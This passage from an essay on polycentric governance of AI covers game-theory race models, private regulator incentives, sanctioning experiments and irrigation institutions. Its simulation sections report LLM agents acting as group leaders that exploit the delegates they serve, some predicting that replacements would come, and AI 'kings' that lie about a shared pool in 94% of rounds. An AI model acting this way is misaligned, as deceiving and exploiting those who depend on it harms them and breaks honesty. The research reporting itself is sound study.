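Developers in Han and colleagues' model follow one of three strategies. They are always safe, always unsafe, or start safe and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. In short races the third strategy does not change the conditions under which safe behaviour spreads, so the basic conflict is between always-safe and always-unsafe developers.

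If a safe developer needs 100 rounds to finish, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the earnings along the way. The following table shows each developer's average payoff per round from the prize alone.

| Risk of disaster | Each of two safe developers | Each of two unsafe developers | Unsafe developer against a safe one | Safe developer against an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
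| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

When the risk of disaster is 20%, both developers earn more if both are unsafe, because the gain from finishing sooner outweighs the expected loss from disaster. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone, where unsafe behaviour spreads and benefits the developers.

At 60%, two safe developers earn 50 each, and two unsafe ones earn 30 each. But when an unsafe developer competes with a safe one, the unsafe developer earns 60 and the safe one earns nothing. Unsafe behaviour therefore spreads, even though it leaves everyone worse off. This is the dilemma zone, the only one of the three zones where regulation is needed according to the model.

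At 90%, cutting corners against a safe rival brings in only 15, so developers mostly choose safety even without a regulator (the compliance zone).

The boundaries of the dilemma zone depend on *s*, the speed of unsafe work relative to safe work. Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when the risk is above 1 − 1/*s*. Safe behaviour tends to spread when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), because it then earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents. With *s* at 1.5, the dilemma zone runs from a risk of 33% to 78%.

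The dilemma zone widens as the number of competitors grows. For races between five developers, the same calculation gives an upper boundary of about 94%, because a developer who stays safe is more likely to face at least one rival who does not. This supports the argument that competition discourages caution and suggests that merging a few developers would reduce the problem but not remove it.

In a long race, earnings along the way matter more than the prize, because a prize that is a million rounds away adds almost nothing per round. If corner-cutting has a 50% chance of being discovered in each round, safe behaviour spreads even at risks below 33%, where the participants would jointly earn more by cutting corners. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators in a long race may need to encourage risk-taking.

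That conclusion and the innovation zone both depend on whose losses are counted. The model measures welfare by what the developers earn. Its results stay the same if a disaster also harms the other participants in the race, but it leaves out harm to the public. In the 20% row of the table, taking the risk would no longer be worthwhile overall if a disaster also caused outsiders losses worth more than two-thirds of the prize. An AI model that could help someone attack a country's hospitals could easily cause more harm than that, and much of the innovation zone would then become part of the dilemma zone.

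### Voluntary pledges and unequal competitors

Penalising all unsafe developers reduces unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone. But Han (2022) reports in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that it also suppresses unsafe behaviour in the innovation zone, where the participants would have gained from it. A regulator that cannot tell which zone it is in may therefore do harm by imposing these penalties.

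*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) tests an alternative in which developers may sign a binding agreement to act safely, or decline and do as they like. Only those who sign and then break the agreement face a penalty. In short races, this led to socially beneficial outcomes in all the scenarios the paper considers, whether an institution or the other developers imposed the penalties, so sanctions in this model do not need a central authority.

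Han uses a more general model to explain the appeal of such agreements. People who propose an agreement cooperate with others like themselves, whereas people who only exploit agreements do badly when they meet each other. A high enough penalty deters those who would sign in bad faith. The burden of arranging the agreement must also be small compared with the benefits of cooperation.

Voluntary pledges resemble the American framework for testing frontier models, which developers can formally decline to join. The mathematical model offers some support for such schemes, but only if someone can detect and punish broken promises. The freedom to decline is valuable because it protects useful risk-taking in the innovation zone, and there is less of this to protect if most of the harm falls on outsiders.

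In the original race model, every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed developers on networks in which each competes only with its neighbours. The results hardly changed on a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours. They changed considerably on networks with a few highly connected hubs and many developers with few connections, where unsafe behaviour became less common at almost all combinations of speed and risk, especially when a developer's neighbours also tended to compete with each other.

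Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could target a minority of influential participants, whose safe behaviour could then spread to others. Laws that apply only to the largest developers are consistent with this approach. But these participants are influential in the model partly because their neighbours copy them when they do well. A small company might instead see a market leader's caution as a chance to catch up.

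### How to pay private regulators

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the race model to regulatory markets, in which AI companies must hire licensed private regulators. The model has 50 regulators and 50 companies. A regulator can pay for good testing, which gives it a chance of catching unsafe companies, or save the money and catch none. An unsafe company that gets caught must develop more slowly than a safe one. Companies can see how much effort a regulator makes before they decide whether to be safe.

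Suppose good testing costs a regulator 1 unit per company, and the government has 3 units per company to spend on regulators. Paying every regulator a flat 3 units has no effect, because careless regulators receive the money too and keep all of it.

The government could instead pay a regulator a bounty of 3 units for every unsafe company it catches. This undermines itself, though it seems efficient because the government pays only for results. If good testing makes companies behave safely, the regulator has nobody to catch and loses 1 unit on each company, so it stops testing well and the companies become unsafe again.

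Bova and colleagues recommend what they call vigilant incentives. The government pays the regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. For example, a good regulator whose companies are all safe receives 3, spends 1 and keeps 2. A careless regulator loses its payment whenever the government discovers a failure. The government would have to discover more than one in three failures to make carelessness less profitable.

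Vigilant incentives worked in the model when good regulators were likely enough to catch unsafe companies. Bova and colleagues also found that, when the risks are uncertain, a regulatory market balances safety against over-regulation much better than a government that regulates companies directly. Except where AI could do great harm to outsiders, they warn against overly generous payments, which can lead to over-regulation.

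The result is useful for designing such a market, but the market would still need a capable central body, because a government that cannot test frontier models itself will rarely know what a private regulator has missed. The assumption of 50 regulators is also optimistic for an industry as concentrated as frontier AI. A regulator that depended on one developer for most of its income would have more to lose by offending that developer than the mathematical model allows for.

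### Local and global sanctioning bodies

The mathematical result that most directly favours polycentric governance comes from research on climate agreements. *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) compares many local sanctioning bodies with a single global one. Its model has 100 players, who form groups of four.

Each player in a group of four starts with 1 unit and can contribute 0.1 to a common goal. If at least three contribute, the group succeeds and everybody keeps what they have left. If fewer do, all four risk losing everything. In a successful group, a contributor ends with 0.9 and a free-rider with 1, so players are tempted to let others contribute.

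Some contributors, known as punishers, pay a further 0.03 to support a body that fines free-riders 0.3, so a free-rider in a successful group ends with 0.7. A global body needs the support of 25 of the 100 players and can fine anyone, while a local body needs one punisher in a group of four and can fine only that group's members. As in the AI race, players tend to copy those who do better and occasionally try something at random.

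With a 20% risk of losing everything, an average of 56.6% of groups succeeded under local bodies, compared with 0.05% under a global one. With a 50% risk, the figures were 97.6% and 95.3%. Local bodies therefore helped far more when the danger seemed small than when it was serious enough to motivate people by itself.

The global body fails because it depends on volunteers. Once 25 players support it as punishers, free-riding becomes unprofitable and mostly disappears. The punishers are then supporting a body that has almost no one to punish, so they gradually become ordinary contributors. When fewer than 25 punishers are left, the body collapses and free-riding returns. The body can form again only if enough players happen to become punishers, whereas a group of four needs only one.

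Vasconcelos and colleagues found a local advantage for a wide range of group sizes. This advantage must eventually disappear as groups grow, since a group that includes the whole population is a global body. They suggest that countries could begin with small groups and move to larger agreements later if necessary. *A well-timed switch from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation* (2020) also favours this sequence.

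A follow-up, *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021), models bodies that can reward contributors as well as fine free-riders. At a risk of 20%, local bodies that only gave rewards had a success rate of 99.87%, compared with 56.6% for those that only imposed fines. Local bodies again did better than global ones at every level of risk. But the model does not limit the budget for rewards, and rewarding every careful developer would be expensive in practice.

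These models weaken the case for central authority less than they may seem to. The result of Vasconcelos and colleagues applies best to international bodies, which usually depend on voluntary contributions. A national government can fund its police by taxing everyone, so it does not need a quarter of its citizens to volunteer for the job. *Central governance based on monitoring and reporting solves the collective-risk social dilemma* (2018) reaches the opposite conclusion to Vasconcelos and colleagues about the same kind of problem, using a model in which a central authority relies on monitoring and reports. *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025) adds elections to the research on how international bodies could arise.

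### Assumptions that do not hold for frontier AI

In the climate model, each group of four has its own target and its own disaster, so a failure in one group does not hurt the others. But a dangerous AI model released in one country can cause harm in all of them. If 25 separate groups each have a 97.6% chance of success and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 54%. Local bodies could therefore prevent most failures and still leave a large chance of a disaster that affects everyone. For frontier models, safety depends more on the success rate of the worst group than on the average.

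The models also assume that the game is repeated. Players try a strategy, see how others do and switch to whatever earns more, and over many rounds the population settles into a pattern. Even a player who suffers a disaster can play again. This may reasonably describe how companies learn from faulty hiring tools or minor data leaks, but it does not fit a catastrophe that ends the game or a race that happens only once, because nobody can learn from the outcome in time.

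The models' populations of 50 or 100 similar players are also a poor match for the handful of companies developing frontier AI. In a large population, one player's change of strategy makes little difference, and the average is fairly predictable. With only a few developers, a single decision can change the outcome for all. Having so few can also make cooperation easier, because large companies can negotiate directly and monitor each other. They can also lobby governments to change the rules, which the companies in these models cannot do.

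To apply the race model, a regulator must know the risk of disaster and how much time a developer saves by skipping precautions. Suppose the risk is 30%. If unsafe work is 1.2 times as fast as safe work, the race is in the dilemma zone and needs regulation. If it is twice as fast, the race is in the innovation zone, where the model implies that developers should be left alone. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, acknowledges that data on such risks and gains are usually unavailable early in a technology's development. By the time a regulator has the data, some of the decisions it wanted to influence may be irreversible.

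## Experiments with people and with AI agents

A mathematical model needs an assumption about how its players choose, and in most models of races and sanctions they copy whoever earns more. An experiment replaces that assumption with the decisions of real people, often playing for money, or of AI agents. It can show how they behave under an institution. But the researcher still sets the rules and payoffs, so the claim that the institution resembles one outside the laboratory needs a separate argument.

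### Talking, fining and voting

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) concludes that self-governance is possible. Its laboratory experiments with groups that shared a resource tested a common assumption among political theorists, that people who are strongly tempted to break a promise will keep it only if an outside authority makes them. Some groups could only talk, either once or repeatedly, some could only penalise each other, and some talked once and could then penalise each other repeatedly.

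Talking may increase cooperation more than penalties do. Earlier experiments had found that people cooperate more when they can punish each other, but only in games with linear costs and benefits. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* used a more realistic, nonlinear game. Letting members penalise each other raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not they could also talk. Non-binding agreements worked significantly better. This is mildly encouraging for voluntary agreements between AI developers, although a developer can gain far more by breaking one than a laboratory participant can.

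Groups that do want penalties can leave the punishing to an authority, but somebody has to pay for it. In the climate model described earlier, the global sanctioning body collapsed because its supporters stopped paying once free-riding had nearly disappeared. One remedy is for the authority to punish people who do not fund it, as well as those who do not contribute to the common good. Researchers call punishing people who do not fund the authority second-order punishment, and they compare such people to tax evaders.

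In *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* (2014), Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues let participants choose between an authority that punished tax evaders and one that did not. Participants who could keep moving between the two communities favoured the lenient authority, while those who had to vote once and accept the majority's choice for all rounds preferred the strict one. The groups that voted also cooperated and earned more, according to the Max Planck Society's *Democracy pays*. Hilbe's explanation is that people will often accept a rule if they know it applies to everyone.

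The result is a problem for designs that rely on exit, because participants who were free to leave moved towards the authority that served them worse. An AI developer has a similar freedom if it can choose which country to work in or which private regulator to hire. The experiment supports letting members vote on a common rule, as long as the losing side cannot then opt out.

A strict authority can also leave people worse off. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, a common fund punished free-riders on the group's behalf. When the fund also punished people who had not paid into it, cooperation became more stable, but the average payoff fell to about €0.51 per person per round, compared with the experiment's highest average of €0.79 and a theoretical maximum of €1.05. Participants would have earned more by abandoning the fund and punishing each other directly.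 The researchers deliberately used a simple and rather wasteful fund to test a mathematical model, so a better-designed authority might lower payoffs less.

Penalties also seem to promote cooperation better when people decide by consensus to punish, according to *Punishment*, a review of the research.

### Fishers and kings

People whose living depends on a shared resource might behave differently from the students who take part in many laboratory experiments. Chávez, Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *The endogenous formation of common pool resource coalitions*, ran the same kind of experiment with Chilean university students and with members of Chile's territorial fisheries, where the state gives groups of fishers rights over particular areas. Participants could form a coalition to defend a resource against poachers. Coalition members paid for monitoring, and the government fined the poachers.

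The fishers often formed a grand coalition that included everyone when monitoring was cheap, and tended to form smaller ones when it was more expensive. They formed coalitions even when they could not deter outsiders, as the mathematical model in the 2021 working paper by Chavez and colleagues had predicted. In that model, large coalitions form only if monitoring is cheap enough to keep poachers out.

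In the experiment, two levels of authority share the work, with the fishers watching the resource and the government supplying the penalty. A similar division could work for chips, which are much easier to monitor than published model weights.

Another experiment gave one member of a group more power than the rest. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes how Cox, Elinor Ostrom and Walker (2011) divided 280 people into 70 groups of four, each of which played once. In one set of games, each group owned a fund of $120. Every $3 a participant took paid that person $1, while every $3 left in the fund paid each of the four members 75 cents. Taking money therefore earned the taker slightly more but left the group as a whole with much less.

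In the equal version, all four participants decided at the same time and could take up to $30 each. In the "boss" version, one participant decided last, after seeing the others' choices, but had the same $30 limit. In the "king" version, the last participant could take everything that remained.

Kings took an average of $18.16 from funds that the group had owned from the start. In another set of games with the same possible payoffs, participants began with private money and chose how much to put into the fund, and kings took an average of only $0.63. People with the same power evidently used it differently depending on where the money had come from. The administrator of a computing pool might likewise show more restraint with machines that members had contributed than with machines that the pool had always owned.

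### Why larger groups are easier to exploit

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) studies groups whose members, unlike the kings' subjects, can leave. It examines how large a group can grow before the threat of exit stops protecting its members, first with a mathematical model and then by comparing the model with the behaviour of AI agents.

In the model, an agent can work alone and pay a fixed cost of κ per round, or join a group that shares the cost equally. One member of each group, the centre, makes the group's decisions. The other members, the delegates, each lose ℓ per round because they no longer control their own affairs. The centre can also exploit a delegate by taking *d* from it each round. Delegates can leave only at set times, after a lock-in of *L* rounds.

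Suppose κ is 30 and ℓ is 20. The table shows how costs change with the size of the group, which includes the centre.

| Group size | Each member's share of the fixed cost | A delegate's total cost | Rise in the centre's share if one member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 35 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| 15 | 2 | 22 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 1 | 21 | 0.03 |

Delegates prefer large groups because their costs keep falling, but the centre of a large group has little reason to care whether any one delegate stays.

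In a group of *m* members, a delegate pays κ/*m* + ℓ, and joining is worthwhile if this is no more than κ, the cost of working alone. The group therefore needs *m* ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ), which gives a minimum size of 30/10, or 3. A delegate in a group of three breaks even, and one in a group of two would do better alone.

The maximum size comes from the centre's temptation to exploit someone. After each round, the game continues with probability δ, so later rounds count for less. Exploiting one delegate throughout the lock-in brings the centre an expected *d*(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ). The delegate then notices and leaves with probability α. If that happens, the centre's share of the cost rises from κ/*m* to κ/(*m* − 1), an increase of κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)) in every later round. The expected loss is therefore αδᴸκ/(*m*(*m* − 1)(1 − δ)). The centre has no reason to exploit anyone as long as this loss is at least as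 large as the gain, which requires

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ/(*d*(1 − δᴸ)).

Suppose *d* = 1, α = 0.8 and δ = 0.9. With a lock-in of one round, the centre gains 1 by exploiting a delegate. The expected loss from doing so is 1.03 in a group of 15 and 0.90 in a group of 16, so the largest accountable group has 15 members. With a lock-in of five rounds, the gain rises to 4.10. The expected loss is then 4.72 in a group of six and 3.37 in a group of seven, so the maximum falls to six.

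If 30 agents must all belong to groups that are both worth joining and accountable, they need at least two centres when the lock-in is one round and at least five when it is five rounds. In either case they can have at most ten, because each group needs at least three members. These conditions rule out a single centre for everyone, so governance has to be polycentric.

Long lock-ins also occur in AI. A university that signs a five-year contract with a computing pool, or a user whose personal agent has learned years of preferences, cannot quickly punish bad treatment by leaving. The model implies that groups should be smaller when commitments are long or detection is poor. If α fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the largest accountable group with a one-round lock-in would shrink from 15 to 10.

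Sometimes no group size is both worth joining and small enough to be accountable. If each delegate lost 27 per round from loss of control instead of 20, a group would need ten members to be worth joining, which is too many for it to be accountable with a five-round lock-in.

The case for several centres also depends on the model's assumption that only exit restrains the centre. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that audits, legal penalties, reputation or a collective walkout could keep larger groups accountable. Several centres also cost more, because each group pays the fixed cost separately. In the example, 30 agents pay a total of 650 per round under five equal groups and 610 under a single centre, even with the single centre's extra delegate losses included. An auditor who prevented exploitation for less than 40 per round would make the single centre cheaper.

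### Thirty agents and their leaders

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations to see whether AI agents would form groups of the predicted size. Each simulation had 30 agents controlled by GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of two models they compared. In each of five matched pairs, one simulation began with a randomly chosen agent as the centre of a group of all 30, while the other began with every agent alone and let any of them volunteer to become a centre.

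Each simulation lasted 20 epochs of five rounds, and the groups could change only between epochs. At that point, delegates who had been exploited had to leave. Centres decided whether to continue, remaining delegates could resign, and one new centre was drawn from the volunteers. Agents without a group could then join one or work alone. For the costs in these simulations, the formulas give a minimum group size of three members and a maximum of seven. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted an epoch as polycentric if at least two groups were within that range.

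All ten simulations became polycentric at some point, and 117 of the 200 epochs met the definition. But the definition is generous, because it doesn't limit how many agents can be outside those two groups. Under the theory, 30 agents would need at least five accountable groups to cover everyone.

| Outcome | Began with one centre | Began with separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric epochs | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
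| Agents' time in groups of three to seven | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Delegates' time under exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from delegation | 104.4% | 91.9% |
| Delegates' share of the gains | −4.4% | 8.1% |

Delegates have a negative share when they lose more to exploitation than they save by joining. This happened in four of the five simulations that began with a single centre and in none of those that began decentralised. A decentralised start was therefore better for delegates, but centres took most of the benefit either way. With only five pairs of simulations, the size of the difference is uncertain.

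The agents' groups kept changing in size. Large groups attracted members because they offered low fees. Their centres exploited some of the members, who then left, and new groups formed around old or new centres. Some groups reached 14 members before they broke up. Every simulation stayed polycentric for at least two epochs in a row, and one stayed polycentric for ten.

The threat of exit did little to deter centres from exploiting delegates, even though exploited delegates always left. In the mathematical model, nobody replaces a delegate who leaves, so the centre's costs stay higher. In the simulations, centres could recruit others, and former delegates often regained the option to return. When deciding to exploit, some centres explicitly predicted that their numbers would recover. This is probably the most useful finding for real institutions, because a provider that can easily attract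 new customers has less reason to treat its existing ones well.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then showed the same situations to GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, without telling it what Luna had done. Both models nearly always volunteered to lead when they could (96.5% of cases for Luna and 99.2% for Sol). They differed more in how they would use the position. Across 1,988 decisions, Sol chose to start exploiting at least one more delegate 41.8% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Luna.

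Both models exploited others more often in groups larger than the theory's maximum of seven members. Sol did so in 31.5% of cases in groups of three to seven and 44% in larger groups, while Luna did so in 20.8% and 28%. This agrees with the theory's claim that scale weakens accountability, but the theory also predicts that centres in groups of three to seven should not exploit anyone.

The models' written explanations suggest a reason for the difference. In the 440 cases where only Sol chose exploitation, Luna mostly wrote that fees would rise if delegates left, while Sol mostly wrote that other members would replace those who left. Such explanations may not reveal what caused a decision. Sol's choices had no effect on the simulations, so the comparison does not show how a society of Sol agents would develop.

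### Elected leaders, unequal power and self-made laws

Other researchers have given AI agents a shared resource and varied who has authority over it. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which groups of eight or 20 agents harvested a resource that partly regrew after each cycle. Four candidates, with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive, proposed policies, and the other agents elected one candidate as leader. The leader's policy was only guidance, because each agent still decided privately how much to take.

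Across 640 simulations, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more than groups without leaders, and their resource lasted 128.6% longer. They also harvested 16.7% more on average than groups with a fixed leader, but that average gives competitive and cooperative fixed leaders equal weight. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be honest, the mean harvest was 179 units under elected leaders, 221 under a fixed cooperative leader, and 101 under a fixed competitive leader.

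Elections therefore protected groups from a bad leader. A group that knew which leader was cooperative would have done better to appoint that leader permanently. The comparison with leaderless groups may also overstate the benefit of elections. Leaderless groups contained only neutral agents, whereas the other groups included candidates with generous personalities, who tended to take little for themselves. Some of the gain may have come from these candidates' restraint rather than from voting.

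Borah turned the boss and king games into a longer simulation in which groups of four AI agents shared a pool for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left in the pool doubled after each round, up to $120, and the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. Borah tested eleven AI models and added a version in which the king also told the others how much was in the pool and could lie about it.

The proportion of simulations that lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than in groups of equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. In the six models whose lies Borah analysed, kings gave a false figure in 94% of rounds. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made little difference in the two models tested, so the agents were probably not just acting out a familiar story. A regulator that depends on a developer's own account of its models is in a similar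 position to the peasants.

GPT-4o kept the pool going in every simulation with an honest king, while several other models never did. Borah also compares AI kings with human ones, reporting that GPT-4o took an average of $17.40 in the first round, against $18.16 for the humans. These figures are hard to trust, because the same comparison has the human peasants leaving only $13.41 in the pool, less than the king supposedly took from it.

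The simulation tests unchecked power more than central governance in general. Peasants cannot talk to each other, punish the king or leave, and no court or election limits what the king does. Even the boss does considerable damage, despite having the same spending limit as everyone else and only the advantage of moving last.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) compares majority rule with a single ruler more directly. Five agents share a fishery for 12 rounds, and each needs seven fish per round to stay in the group. They write laws as short computer programs, which can limit catches, move fish between members or expel someone. Software tests each proposal, the agents vote, and the laws that pass take effect automatically.

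When fish were plentiful, 75% of groups that could make laws lasted to the end without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups that could not. There were 40 simulations of each kind, and the difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. When the fishery shrank until it could support only 28 fish per round, fewer than the 35 needed, 2.5% of groups that could make laws lasted without anyone starving, and none of the other groups did.

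Rehm then tried other arrangements under the same severe shortage, and extra resources helped more than a change in who decided. When one agent, the ruler, could pass laws alone, 15% of groups survived without starvation. With majority voting and a common reserve of 100 units, 27.5% did. In the ordinary version, majorities passed only 3.4% of proposals to expel members, and a ruler could break such deadlocks. But the improvement under a ruler was not statistically significant, and groups that expelled members still counted as successes if nobody starved. Ten of the eleven successful groups with a reserve kept all five members.

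The way a law was presented also strongly affected votes. Rehm asked agents to vote on different versions of a law that would expel a member. They approved the law 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen later and the preview named nobody. Most voters in the second case still mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so few had missed it. Whoever designs the ballot in a system like this has some power over the result, even without a vote.

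### From simulated agents to states and companies

Simulation results can depend heavily on details that seem minor. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had four AI buyers and four AI sellers trade under five sets of rules, keeping everything else the same. The agents achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade when a central market collected and matched all the bids, but only 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs.

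This result is a warning for Krier's proposal because it shows that AI agents can miss deals that would benefit both sides. But in the experiment, each side of a pair made only one offer and could not look for a better partner or keep negotiating, whereas Krier's agents would be able to do both. The best rules also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved all the possible gains in the central market but only 35% in an auction where agents acted one at a time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in that auction than in the central market. A study of one model under one set of rules could therefore easily give the wrong impression of both.

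Simulations are good at exposing loopholes. For example, a legislature considering a scheme that relies on people being able to leave a provider could learn from *The Delegation Dilemma* to ask how quickly the provider would replace those who left. Researchers can also rerun a simulation with one rule changed, which they can't do with a country. Where AI agents themselves manage budgets or allocate computing time, their behaviour in a simulation is fairly direct evidence of how they would behave in real use, at least for the same model under similar instructions.

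The percentages do not apply to states or companies. Governments have courts, elections and officials who may refuse orders, and companies have employees, shareholders and legal duties. Simulated agents have none of these unless the researcher adds them. Leaving is also usually much harder for a citizen or a country than for a simulated delegate.

In the model used in *The Delegation Dilemma*, exploitation harms only members of the group, who can respond by leaving. Releasing a dangerous AI model harms people outside any group the developer wants to keep, so they cannot discourage the release by leaving. The results are therefore relevant to a shared computing pool or data cooperative, but they give no reason to let several bodies release frontier models independently.

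Many centres may also be less independent than they appear. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish the number of centres from the diversity of their behaviour, since centres that use the same AI model might respond in the same way. In about a third of cases, Luna and Sol differed on whether to exploit, which suggests that using different models can help. The experiment did not test whether centres run by the same model make the same mistakes. If they do, regulators that all rely on one model would have the same weakness as developers that share a safety test.

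## What older layered institutions show

The simulations of AI agents ran for at most 100 rounds. Farmers around the Spanish city of Valencia have met to set the rules for their shared canals for at least 550 years, and probably for close to 1,000, according to Ostrom (1990) in *Governing the Commons*. Institutions like theirs have survived droughts, wars and changes of government, which makes them a harder test of layered authority than a laboratory can provide. But they govern water, fish, trade or computer networks, so some of their features may not carry over to AI.

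### The irrigators of Valencia

The Turia River waters the Huerta, a plain where about 20,000 farmers grow vegetables, rice and oranges, mostly on plots smaller than a hectare. They belong to ten irrigation communities. *Encounters with the moral economy of water* (Trawick, Ortega-Reig and Palau-Salvador, 2014) is based on several years of studying these communities. Each one is entitled to a fixed percentage of the river's water, writes its own rules and employs guards. Its members elect a working farmer as syndic, or chief executive.

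Within a community, water passes from field to field in a fixed order, starting at the top of the canal. Farmers take what their crops need when their turn comes, and those who aren't ready wait for the next round. Monitoring takes very little effort because the next farmer in line is usually standing nearby and cares a lot about how much the one before takes.

The second level is a court, the Tribunal de las Aguas (water tribunal), where the syndics of eight canals meet outside the cathedral every Thursday at noon. According to the tribunal's *Operation*, a guard or a farmer presents the complaint and the accused replies, without lawyers or written documents. The syndic of the canal concerned takes no part in the deliberation. Syndics from the other side of the river from the accused's farm propose the sentence, and nobody can appeal it.

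According to the tribunal, each canal's ordinances set the penalties, and that canal's syndic carries out the sentence. The higher level therefore supplies judges with no stake in the dispute, who apply the communities' own rules. The Cosmos Institute instead describes the tribunal as a higher level that supplies the baseline rules for local governance.

After the trials, the syndics meet separately about the whole river. When the river is low, they decide how far to open each canal's gates and whether to request water from Moncada, the largest community, which has its own court. A government Water Commissioner settles disagreements between Moncada and the others. A district water authority, which runs three dams upstream, suggested a timetable around 1980 that the communities still follow. Those on the right bank irrigate from Monday to midday on Thursday, and those on the left bank have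 the rest of the week.

Trawick and colleagues interviewed 113 farmers, syndics, guards and hired irrigators. Of these, 96% agreed that everyone within a community receives water equally often when it is scarce, and 86% thought the same was true across all ten communities. No written rule requires this. The researchers found many of the farmers by approaching them in the fields, so the percentages may not represent all 20,000 farmers, but they fit the older records.

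Some of those records come from Castellón, a similar system nearby, where in 1443 guards and farmers brought 441 cases that ended in fines. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had 25 chances a year to take water out of turn. The roughly 200 recorded thefts amount to 0.8% of those 25,000 chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts in four, farmers would still have followed the rule about 97% of the time. Most fines were a few pennies, although the syndic kept two-thirds of each one and could have charged much more.

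Peris-Albentosa (2015), in *Las huertas valencianas*, agrees that Valencian water users had real autonomy, but thinks Ostrom and the scholars she relied on exaggerated how democratic, stable and peaceful their institutions were. On the canal at Alzira, every landowner had a vote in the general council between 1620 and 1768, but a small committee dominated by town councillors chose the proposals, which the general council routinely approved. When local irrigators resisted an extension of the canal, the king put his own judges in charge from 1767, and representative government did not return until new ordinances in 1845.

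On other canals, some groups had priority whenever water was short, and resentment over this occasionally turned violent. Peris-Albentosa still regards the region's canals as a success, partly because these conflicts led irrigators to negotiate better rules. But an institution's age is weak evidence that its users governed it throughout, since a canal can operate for centuries while the people who depend on it lose control for decades at a time.

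The tribunal also has no control over where people build, though it can convict outsiders who damage the canals. Between 1965 and 2009, the communities it serves lost 40% of their irrigated land, largely to urban growth.

### Tests of Ostrom's principles across many cases

A single famous system cannot show which of its features matter, so Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, gathered 91 studies relevant to Ostrom's eight principles. From the more detailed studies, they coded 77 cases of communities managing forests, fisheries, pastures or irrigation. They recorded which principles were present in each case and whether it was a long-term success or a clear failure. Three of the principles combine two conditions, so they tested the two parts of each separately.

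| Condition | Present in successes | Present in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors answer to the users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Benefits are in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
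| Penalties grow with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Disputes are quick and cheap to settle | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Outside governments accept users' right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Smaller bodies sit inside larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every condition was more common among the successes. The weakest result is for nested institutions, which matter most to layered designs. They were present in 87% of successes but also in 65% of failures, and a gap at least that large would appear about 6.5% of the time even if nesting made no difference. Adding levels of authority evidently does not make a badly run system succeed. The result for monitors who answered to the users is much stronger, since nearly all the successes had them and only one of the failures did.

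Two forests in Nepal, both with paid guards, illustrate why that might be. In the Jyalachitti forest, the households that used the forest paid and supervised the guards. In the Dhulikhel forest, local authorities paid the guards, and the municipality banned all harvesting, even of the fallen twigs that villagers had always collected for firewood. Compliance was poor, and people were taking too much wood. Rules also have to be enforced. Cox and colleagues cite three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra that all had graduated penalties, but only the one that applied them strictly managed its forest well.

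These counts do not prove that the principles cause success. A study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards after a forest was already in trouble. Elsewhere, monitors and meetings may be more common in prosperous communities because struggling ones cannot afford them. Coders also left a condition blank when a study did not mention it, which is why the totals in the table vary so much.

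The evidence is also biased towards survivors, because Ostrom derived her principles largely from institutions that had lasted a long time. The review by Cox and colleagues does include failures, but a group that collapsed in its second year is less likely to attract a researcher than one that has lasted for centuries. If many short-lived groups also had clear boundaries and nested bodies, the principles would look more useful than they are. Cox and colleagues also defined success as good long-term management of the resource, so a canal run by a few powerful families could count as successful.

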